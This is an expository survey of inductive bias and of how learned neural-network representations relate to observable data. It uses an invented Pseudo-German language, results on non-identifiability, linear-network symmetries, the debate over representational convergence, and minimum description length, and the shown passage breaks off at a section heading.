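# Inductive biases and the distance between learned AI representations and observable data

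## Observable regularities, hidden structure and inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. The learner, whether a computer program or a child picking up a language, must generalise from a finite number of examples to new cases. Sometimes it can do this using input-output regularities, which are patterns that an onlooker could state using only what the learner observes. Sometimes it infers hidden structure, which consists of variables, states or forms that explain the data but never appear in them. Jarosz (2019), in *Computational Modeling of Phonological Learning*, counts stored word forms, syllables and, on some theories, the rules of pronunciation among the things a child must infer without observing them. Artificial neural networks raise the same issue, because people train them on inputs and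 outputs alone, but the internal representations that connect the two need not resemble either.

The distance between a model's inner variables and the observable data matters for generalisation, because two models can give the same output on every training example and different outputs on the next input if they represent the examples differently. It also matters for checking a model, because someone who looks only for familiar features of the data will miss a variable that does not appear in the data.

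### A small invented language

In *Learning phonological underlying representations*, Wang and Hayes use Pseudo-German, an invented language of nine nouns, each with a singular and a plural, to illustrate a program that learns sound patterns. Square brackets enclose a surface form, which is a word part as speakers pronounce it, and slashes enclose an underlying form, which is the single stored form from which a learner derives the pronunciations.

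| Meaning | Singular | Plural | Underlying stem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | [bet] | [beda] | /bed/ |
| turtle | [lop] | [loba] | /lob/ |
| plane | [mik] | [miga] | /mig/ |
| dog | [mot] | [mota] | /mot/ |
| soup | [pap] | [papa] | /pap/ |
| beer | [bek] | [beka] | /bek/ |

The other three nouns, [es] "wine", [nur] "light" and [to] "toe", also just add [a]. The consonants [b], [d] and [g] are voiced, meaning the vocal folds vibrate during them, and [p], [t] and [k] are their voiceless counterparts. The noun for "cat" ends in [t] when it stands alone but has [d] in the plural, whereas the noun for "dog" has [t] in both.

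A listing learner of this language memorizes all eighteen words, including [bet] for one cat and [beda] for several. A storing learner keeps one form per word part (/bed/ for "cat", /mot/ for "dog", /a/ for the plural) and a rule that makes certain voiced consonants voiceless at the end of a word. For the singular of "cat", it applies the rule to /bed/ and gets [bet]. For the plural, it joins /bed/ to /a/ and gets [beda], because the rule does not apply when the [d] is not final. The stem /mot/ stays the same in both forms. Both learners reproduce all eighteen words correctly.

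Suppose both learners are given a new plural, [lida] "lamps", and must produce the singular. The storing learner strips off /a/, keeps /lid/, applies its rule and produces [lit]. The listing learner has no entry for the singular, so it cannot produce one without an additional mechanism, such as copying the pattern of the most similar noun.

The storing learner's advantage is limited, though, when the new word is given in the singular, as [lit]. Both /lit/ and /lid/ would produce [lit], so the plural could be [lita] or [lida]. The training words help little, since three of the nouns that end in [p], [t] or [k] change their consonant in the plural and three do not. Linguists call this kind of trial with made-up words a wug test, and Wang and Hayes note that adults who take one tend to match the frequencies of the patterns in their own vocabulary.

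A learner could instead store /bet/ and voice voiceless consonants between vowels, which gives [beda] correctly. But the same rule would turn /mot/ plus /a/ into [moda], and the plural of "dog" is [mota]. That one form rules out the voicing rule, at least for a learner that does not allow exceptions. A learner that does allow them could keep the rule and mark "dog", "soup" and "beer" as exceptions.

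### Training a network on the same words

A neural network could learn these words too. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, describe the basic machinery. Artificial neurons sit in layers, with an input layer at one end, an output layer at the other and one or more hidden layers between them. Each neuron holds a number, its activation, and each connection carries a weight. The activation of neuron i depends on the neurons j in the layer before it:

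aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to i, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The constant bᵢ shifts the threshold at which the neuron becomes active. (Its usual name is "bias", which has nothing to do with inductive bias.)

For Pseudo-German, an engineer might code a noun and its number, such as "cat, singular", as the input and the sounds [bet] as the correct output, or label. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The network produces an output, and the training program measures how far it is from the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, repeats this over small batches of examples many thousands of times. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the general point that each setting of the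 weights determines one function from inputs to labels, and that learning consists in finding a good setting. Training error is the share of training examples that the function gets wrong. A model generalises if it also does well on examples that were not in its training data.

This training procedure scores the network's output but doesn't specify what the hidden layers should contain. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) defines a network's internal representation of an input x as the vector a(x) of the activations of all its hidden neurons. After training on Pseudo-German, the vectors for "cat, singular" and "dog, singular" might differ in a component that tracks whether the stem has a voiced final consonant, although the network ends both words in [t]. Or the network might have no such component and have memorised eighteen separate answers. Its training error would be zero in both cases.

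### Why the examples never settle the matter

The ambiguity also arises with larger vocabularies, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a learner has seen the correct output for m of n possible inputs, and there are k possible outputs, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what it has seen. At any unseen input, these functions split evenly among the k outputs, with kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions producing each one.

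In their worked example the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and the data are three points: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ matches the data perfectly, and at 0 it gives 9. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over all the fitting functions ends up with probability 1/19 on each possible answer for 0. It has memorised three points and learned nothing about the other sixteen.

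Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we cannot prefer f₁ to f₂ on the grounds that f₁ belongs to a small family, where a good fit is less likely to be a fluke. f₁ is one of the 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, but f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The second family looks contrived, but calling it that already brings in a preference. The learner cannot appeal to what worked on earlier problems either, because the same count applies one level up. However many complete functions it has met, every possible function remains open for the next problem.

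So the preference has to come from somewhere other than the data. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists ways engineers supply it, including the network's architecture, penalties added to the training error, and the choice of optimisation method. Convolutional layers are a familiar architectural example. They apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a pattern that moves produces the same response in its new place, and the network does not have to learn each position separately.

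Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes some functions, from a preference bias, which keeps them available but ranks them. Restriction seems to explain little of how modern networks generalise. They describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images after training on the true labels. A network that can fit random labels rules out very few functions in advance, so whatever favours the useful functions must rank them above others that also fit the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias, which combines a flexible space of functions with a mild preference for simpler ones. Simplicity might mean, for instance,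 a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model and then the data given the model.

Researchers can also measure a model's inductive bias from its behavior, without inspecting its internals. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a learning algorithm's inductive bias as the functions it tends to learn. Its method, similar in spirit to a wug test, is to fit a large pretrained model to many small artificial data sets, one at a time, and look at how it extrapolates from each.

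Much of the inductive bias in Wang and Hayes's program is explicit. The program splits words into parts and collects the pronunciations of each part, which for "cat" are [bet] and [bed]. In the Pseudo-German run, only these two can be the underlying form, and each starts with probability 0.5. The researchers also supply three constraints, which act as penalties with adjustable weights. The table shows the weights before and after training.

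| Penalty on | Starting weight | Learned weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a voiced consonant such as [d] at the end of a word | 1 | 19.05 |
| a voiceless consonant such as [t] between vowels | 1 | 0.01 |
| a difference in voicing between stored and spoken form | 1 | 10.09 |

The probability of a pronunciation is proportional to exp(−H), where H is the sum of its penalties. For /bed/, the pronunciation [bed] has a total penalty of 19.05 and [bet] has 10.09, so [bet] has a probability above 99.9%. For /mot/ plus /a/, the correct [mota] has a total penalty of 0.01, compared with 10.09 for [moda]. The underlying form /bed/ ends up with a probability above 0.999. However, the program had only two candidates to choose from and was given the relevant constraints.

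The search gets much harder with fewer limits on stored forms. In Jarosz's example, a language deletes consonants at the end of words, so the data put no limit on how many consonants a learner might store there. Wang and Hayes study how far stored forms may differ from pronounced ones, and they vary the limit along a graded scale. Stored forms and rules also depend on each other. If a learner with the wrong grammar outputs [bed] as the word for a single cat, the error could be in the stored form or the rule, and the learner would need to know one to correct the other.

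### Two directions of abstractness

Abstractness is the degree to which an internal representation departs from anything observable. It can separate things that look alike. The words for "cat" and "dog" both end in [t], but the storing learner treats one [t] as an underlying /d/ and the other as an underlying /t/. A representation can also merge things that look different, as when the stems [bet] and [bed] both derive from /bed/. A single stored form may well do both.

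In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turn the two directions into tests for models that predict sequences. One of their examples is a simplified Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the state of the game is the number of disks in each column. Opening with column 3 and then column 5 leads to the same position as opening with 5 and then 3, so the same moves are legal from then on. Their compression test checks whether a model permits the same continuations after two such sequences. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

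The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the study of formal languages, guarantees that any two distinct states can be told apart by some continuation, though it may be a long one. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that always assigns each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it carries no information about the board. Two positions with plenty of room left in every column allow the same moves for a long time, and the difference shows only when a column fills up. In Pseudo-German, the distinguishing continuation is much shorter, because the hidden difference between "cat" and "dog" doesn't show in the singular but appears as soon as the plural ending follows.

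This gives a rough way to distinguish abstract structure that has observable consequences from abstract structure that has none. The /d/ in /bed/ has an observable consequence because it predicts [beda]. But a learner could also store two kinds of /t/ that behave identically in every word, and no test on its outputs would reveal the distinction.

### Three things one might want to recover

Several methods for keeping representations close to the data, or at least legible, require that one thing can be recovered from another, but they differ in what must be recovered and from what.

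A designer may want the input x to be recoverable from the hidden activations a(x). The storing learner meets this requirement for "cat, singular", since /bed/ and the devoicing rule together give back [bet]. The Connect-4 column counts fail it, because counts of one disk in column 3 and one in column 5 don't show which disk fell first. Merging inputs always loses the information that distinguished them. Requiring reconstruction therefore discourages merging, but it doesn't prevent a model from keeping the whole input and adding hidden distinctions.

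Suppose that speakers really do produce Pseudo-German from /bed/ and a devoicing rule. Whether a learner could recover these hidden causes from the speakers' words depends on whether they are identifiable, meaning that the data determine the hidden variables uniquely, up to stated transformations such as a change of labels. The singular [bet] is not enough, since a stored /bet/ would sound the same. If the learner also hears [beda] and [mota], and is limited to one stored form per stem and rules without exceptions, the learner can conclude that the stored form is /bed/. Without those limits, the list of eighteen pronunciations fits the data just as well.

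Finally, decodability means that a simple, newly fitted reader, called a probe, can extract some specified content from a model's activations. For a network that has learned Pseudo-German, a probe might take the hidden activations for "cat, singular" and predict whether the plural will have a [d].

Information can be present without being decodable in this sense. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that a simple linear reader cannot extract until the brain has processed it further. They also point out that a system may hold information in an easily readable format without using it. A successful probe of the Pseudo-German network therefore doesn't show whether the network relies on the decoded information when it produces [beda]. To find out, an experimenter would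 have to alter the activations and see whether the plural changes.

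## What the training data determine about a model's internal variables

Ebtekar and colleagues used a counting argument to show that many functions fit the same training examples. Even if the data included the output for every input, leaving only one function, many settings of the weights would compute it. Networks with these settings are functionally equivalent, but their internal representations can differ a great deal.

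### One function, many representations

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, which works like the networks described earlier but without ReLU. A matrix of weights W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and another matrix W₂ turns those into the output W₂h. Now choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations become Qh, but the output is

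W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is what it was before.

Suppose a network has to copy two numbers from its input to its output. In a plain version, the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, so the hidden activations equal the input. A skewed version uses a matrix Q with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −10) and (0, 1).

| Input | Hidden activations, plain | Hidden activations, skewed | Output of both |
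| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |

The hidden vectors for these inputs are at right angles in the plain network but only about six degrees apart in the skewed one. Anyone who judged abstractness by such angles would conclude that the skewed network almost merges the two inputs, even though both networks give the same output for every pair of numbers. This freedom has limits, because an invertible Q never merges two inputs completely. A linear probe fitted to the skewed network can also undo Q, so it can recover the same content as one fitted to the plain network. But a probe fitted to the plain network would give wrong answers on the skewed one.

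*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every perfect solution for two-layer linear networks. The derivation requires the hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, but it assumes nothing about the structure of the training data or the learning algorithm. The set of solutions is larger than the swap with Q suggests, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them, and can respond in any way to input directions that never occur in training.

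In one example, a network has to map items, coded as random vectors, to positions in a hierarchy. The researchers found a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarity between two items' representations in that network is unrelated to their places in the hierarchy. The researchers then examined which further requirements would rule out such arbitrary representations.

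| Requirement added to a perfect fit | Leaves only one pattern of similarities in the hidden layer? |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Lowest error on another data set | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Smallest hidden activations and output weights | Yes |
| Smallest weights in both layers | Yes |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |

In the copying networks, for example, noise in the inputs passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for both networks, so it affects both equally. Error on new data also depends only on this product, so good test performance in this setting is not evidence about the hidden layer.

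The two networks respond differently to noise in their weights. If noise adds 0.01 to the top-left entry of W₂ in the skewed network, the output for (0, 1) moves to (0.1, 1), because that entry multiplies a hidden activation of 10. In the plain network, an error of 0.01 in any single weight moves the output for either input in the table by at most 0.01. The sum of all squared weights is 4 for the plain network and 204 for the skewed one, and Braun and colleagues prove that the expected error under weight noise grows with a closely related sum.

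Even the requirements that work leave the hidden layer free to rotate or reflect, but these operations preserve every similarity. But the requirements don't all select the same similarities. In the hierarchy task, minimising the hidden activations and output weights gives similarities that follow the hierarchy alone, while minimising the weights in both layers gives similarities that mix the hierarchy with chance resemblances among the input vectors. The choice of penalty therefore affects how much of the inputs' own structure the representation keeps.

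The analysis covers which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Gradient descent may well favour low-norm solutions without an explicit norm penalty, as part of a wider simplicity bias.

Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, although the exact output values could change. They also made edits that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. However, adding noise to the weights degraded the edited networks faster than the originals.

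### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines whether ordinary training, which doesn't aim to hide elephants, produces representations that are odd in less obvious ways.

The material comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network generated each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its hue, saturation and brightness. A visitor looked at 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT varied the parents' weights and wiring to make the next generation. The site set no target, but one line of descent produced an image of a skull.

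The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using stochastic gradient descent, to match the skull image at every pixel. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

Each network's only input is a position in a picture, so the researchers could draw each hidden neuron's activation as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Distinct neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The gradient-trained network contains irregular patterns whose left and right halves don't match until the output layer. The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained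 network, varying a weight distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

This contrast is the main evidence for the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, according to which training toward a fixed objective tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and tie together features that should vary independently (entanglement). A fractured network resembles a learner of Pseudo-German who stores [bet] and [bed] separately although both could be derived from one form. Its representations stay close to the individual data points, and it has no single internal variable for the regularity that covers them.

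Kumar and colleagues doubt that the gradient-trained network, like the skewed copying network, contains the same tidy features in different coordinates, because its hidden patterns are full of fine, arbitrary detail that looks little like a skull. They also report that the disorder remains when they re-express the activations along their main directions of variation, or when they move the weights in random directions.

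The evidence from changing the weights seems weaker for this point than the pictures of the neurons, because small changes to its weights also disrupt the skewed copying network, whose only defect is an awkward choice of coordinates. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, analyses fractured representations as a result of freedom in the choice of internal coordinates.

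Drawing a single image is also an unusual task because every pixel is a training example. There are no new inputs on which the gradient-trained network could do worse, so weight changes serve as a proxy for a test of adaptability. The researchers chose by hand which weight changes to display, aiming to show both networks at their best, though they released the full set. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images. But all of these targets came from evolved networks that people had selected over many generations, so the comparison covers only images that an orderly network of this kind is known to be able to draw.

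The comparison also does not isolate gradient descent as the cause. In earlier experiments, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks toward finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human guidance. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. The order of learning may matter as well, since symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors long before anything like a face. Kumar and colleagues did not test what happens when one network has to draw many skulls. They think it might develop a shared representation of symmetry, or might just become more fractured while fitting the data better.

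Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also have fractured representations, but their evidence for these models is indirect. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up some pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make that mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can give the right answers and still have fractured representations. This is true, but it means right answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it in a large model requires experiments on the model's internals.

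### What experiments on the internals can establish

Any such experiment has a finite number of trials, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims about a network's mechanism those trials can establish.

An experimenter might test the claim that some set of three hidden units is enough to carry a certain variable. Of the mechanisms for which this claim is false, one is hardest to distinguish from the real network in the planned experiment. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against that mechanism when the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions as well as possible. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to confirm the claim eventually and has an error rate of α needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With an error rate of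 5% and a D* of 0.01, measured with natural logarithms, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

D* can be exactly zero for experiments that measure only outputs. He and colleagues constructed a network with feedback loops among four noisy units, and a chain in which each unit unreliably copies the one before it. At a chosen delay after the input, the two systems have the same output probabilities. But their integrated information, a measure of how far the parts of a system act as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the looped network and 0 for the chain. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes the two systems, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

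But partial access isn't always enough to distinguish mechanisms. If the experimenter records three of the four units in a looped network and never the fourth, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data.

Such differences also arise in networks that nobody designed to match. The same researchers trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. To find where each network stored the running parity, they replaced the activations of a set of hidden units with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

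Researchers found something similar in language models. On a task that requires finishing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 small needs three attention heads, components that move information between words. Five models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random starting point, each need two.

These counts depend partly on the cut-off. A small change in the success rate can push a network across the 90% line, so networks whose counts differ by one head may differ only modestly. At a cut-off of 95%, one language model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. Claims are also harder to verify when the best set's success rate is close to the cut-off, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. When the researchers skipped those trials and relied on the success rates on 100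 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

A proper test can, however, support claims about mechanism. He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, each of the form "at most k heads suffice". They confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Such a result establishes how many heads are enough to carry an answer, but not what else those heads represent or whether any of it matches the hidden causes of the data.

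### When the data do fix hidden variables

A learner has access only to observations, not to the process that generated them. Without further assumptions, observations do not determine their hidden causes, which means the causes are not identifiable. Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to learn a separate variable for each independent factor behind unlabelled data. If there are at least two factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every new variable and still leave the joint distribution of the variables unchanged. A model built on the mixed variables can then generate exactly the same data as the true model.

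Suppose that a collection of images shows disks whose size z₁ and brightness z₂, on suitable scales, vary independently and follow a standard normal distribution. Define two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The blends u and v are also independent and standard normal, so even with unlimited images, a learner could not tell whether the underlying factors are size and brightness or u and v. This ambiguity resembles the swap with Q, but it concerns the causes of the data and not just a model's internal variables.

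An auxiliary variable can remove the ambiguity. This is an additional observation, such as a class label or a time stamp, on which the distribution of the hidden variables depends. Suppose the disks come in two labelled groups. Group A is as before, but in group B size has a variance of 4 while brightness still has a variance of 1. The covariance of u and v in group B is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. A learning method that requires independent factors within each group can rule out u and v and keep size and brightness.

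Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove a much more general result of this type. The auxiliary variable is again a class label, and what matters is that the classes are diverse. In their running example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Their theorem on pairs of classes makes the following assumptions, here in plain words:

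- The concepts produce the picture through a smooth function that loses no information, so that different combinations of concepts never give the same picture.
- Within a class, the concepts vary independently of one another.
- The learner's model matches the true distribution of pictures in every class exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data.
- The learner's model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does.
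- The effect of the class on the concepts varies enough across samples to expose those links.

The learned variables for what is unique to sharks therefore do not change with anything that belongs to turtles. This theorem separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but it doesn't by itself separate "predator" from "sleek body". Zheng and colleagues show that, with enough diversity across all the classes, the learner can recover every concept that depends on the class, up to the order of the variables and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one.

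The theorem doesn't require the researcher to specify in advance what kind of concepts to expect or what form the generating function takes, which is an advance over results that assume, for example, that concepts combine linearly. But the condition on the number of links is itself a preference for simpler structure. The data determine the concepts only in combination with that inductive bias, just as the words of Pseudo-German singled out /bed/ only with added limits.

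Other theorems concern the trained models themselves and ask when two of them must share a representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give a label y, given an input x, the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the model's final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Language models that predict the next word fit this description, with the preceding text as x and the next word or word fragment as y.

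The known theorem for such models needs a diversity condition: the representations and the label vectors must extend in every direction of the space. This requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next words or fragments, far more than the dimensions of its final layer. When the condition holds and two models assign the same probability to every label for every input, their representations satisfy f(x) = Af′(x) for a single invertible matrix A, so their final layers can differ only by a swap like Q.

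If two models' representations match up to a linear map, a linear probe can read the same content from both. But their individual neurons need not correspond, and the map can change angles, distances and even which inputs are nearest neighbours, as it does in the skewed copying network. The theorem covers only the final representation, so earlier layers can still differ.

The guarantee also depends on the outputs being exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that models can come arbitrarily close in their outputs while their representations stay far from being linear transformations of each other. A small version of their construction uses an image classifier with a two-dimensional final layer and four labels. The label vectors point north for "cat", east for "dog", south for "truck" and west for "ship", and each image's representation points the same way as its label's vector. A second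 classifier swaps the directions for "dog" and "truck". No linear map converts one arrangement into the other, because "cat" and "truck" are opposites in the first and at right angles in the second.

Suppose that the correct label's score, f(x)·g(y), is 10 and that labels whose vectors are at right angles to f(x) score 0. Both classifiers then give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is below 0.001, and lengthening the label vectors brings it arbitrarily close to zero. For a picture of a cat, the original classifier ranks "dog" above "truck" and the rearranged one does the opposite, but both probabilities are so small that the difference barely affects the usual training error. So the labels in the training data don't determine whether a cat should be represented more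 like a dog or more like a truck.

Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on log-probabilities, that is sensitive to differences among improbable labels. If two models' output distributions are close by this measure, their representations must be similar. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

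### Whether large models converge on one representation

If larger networks learn similar representations, data and training may determine internal variables more tightly than the theorems require. Huh and colleagues made a bold version of this claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. Part of their argument was that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks, which leaves fewer solutions for different networks to learn.

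Their evidence came largely from measuring neighbour overlap. A researcher gives an image model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. For each picture-caption pair, the researcher lists the k other items with the nearest representations in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable models.

Convergence may have explanations other than simplicity. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a model, based on deep linear networks, in which the alignment is perfect, and attributes this to entropy maximisation rather than to any of the mechanisms others had conjectured. Braun and colleagues show that even two-layer linear networks have many equivalent solutions, so if networks of this family agree perfectly, something besides the fit to the data must be selecting among those solutions.

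In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question whether the convergence is real. Much of the literature relies on global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another. For unrelated representations with d dimensions and n samples, the chance level of CKA is roughly proportional to d/n, so wider models can get higher scores even if their representations are no more alike. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, regardless of width. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 samples, it is 1%.

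Depth can also inflate the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing, so that pictures go with the wrong captions, and recomputing the reported score many times, including the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. They then count only the part of a score that exceeds a threshold from these shuffled runs. After this calibration, the global measures largely stopped rising with model size. Neighbour overlap still showed significant agreement, but the distances between neighbours did not converge. They therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge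 on which items are close to each other but not on a common overall geometry.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average raw CKA of 0.897 on the problems that most of the models failed, against 0.830 on those that most solved. They take this as evidence that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning. However, mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern, and the group of hard problems was slightly smaller, which by itself raises the CKA expected by chance. They also found that untrained models with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which makes it doubtful that a high raw score reflects something the models have learned about the world.

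The Aristotelian reading has met objections from two sides. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the least total length. This comparison is global but uses only which items are linked. Agreement on the trees survived calibration and generally grew with model capability. It weakened, at both the local and the global scale, as link lengths were required to match more closely. On this view, models converge on relations among items, near and far, and much less on distances.

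Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that comparing trees adds much to comparing nearest neighbours. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees in the image and language models they studied. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links exceeded the chance level, but the study did not establish a trend with model size.

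In a study by Koepke and colleagues, neighbour overlap collapsed on larger sets of test items when k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger set lie closer together, which makes the test finer. When they increased k in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their comparisons.

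Shi and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues mainly about the global trend that disappeared after calibration. Calibrating the highest score over all layer pairs can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective dimension of the representations. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed a trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

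## Description length as a training objective

When many hypotheses fit the data, a learner can choose the one that gives the shortest overall description. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978. The learner looks for the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and |D:H| is the number of bits it takes to state the data D to someone who already has H. Because both terms are in bits, a learner can weigh the cost of a hidden form or rule against what it saves.

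### A message in two parts

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the sum as the length of a message. Alice has a set of inputs with their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice must send him the labels without error. She first sends a model, using |H| bits. She then uses |D:H| bits to send whatever else Bob needs to recover the labels from the model's predictions. This is called a two-part code. A model that memorises every label makes the first part long and the second part short, and a model that ignores the patterns in the labels does the opposite.

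The length of the second part follows from a basic result in information theory. If a model gives an outcome the probability p, the best code spends log₂(1/p) bits on it. An outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 costs three, and a certain outcome costs nothing. Over a sequence of symbols these costs add up to

|D:H| = −Σ log₂ q(cᵢ),

where q(cᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that actually came next. This is the cross-entropy loss, the error that engineers already minimise when they train a network to predict the next word.

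In the artificial language aⁿbⁿ, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose that after each a, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. A model with the right probabilities uses 0.51 bits to encode each a after the first and 1.74 bits for the first b. The rest of the string is then fixed and needs no more bits. The string aabb takes 2.25 bits, and the average over all lengths is 2.94 bits. A model that doesn't count the a's can't predict exactly where the b's end, so it uses more bits on every string.

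Training programs usually average this loss over symbols. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) identifies this average code length as the usual criterion for language models. Averaging makes no difference when fit is the only goal, but it does once |H| is added. The MDL objective uses the total loss over the data set, so an extra bit in the model is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more than one bit.

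### The price of a rule

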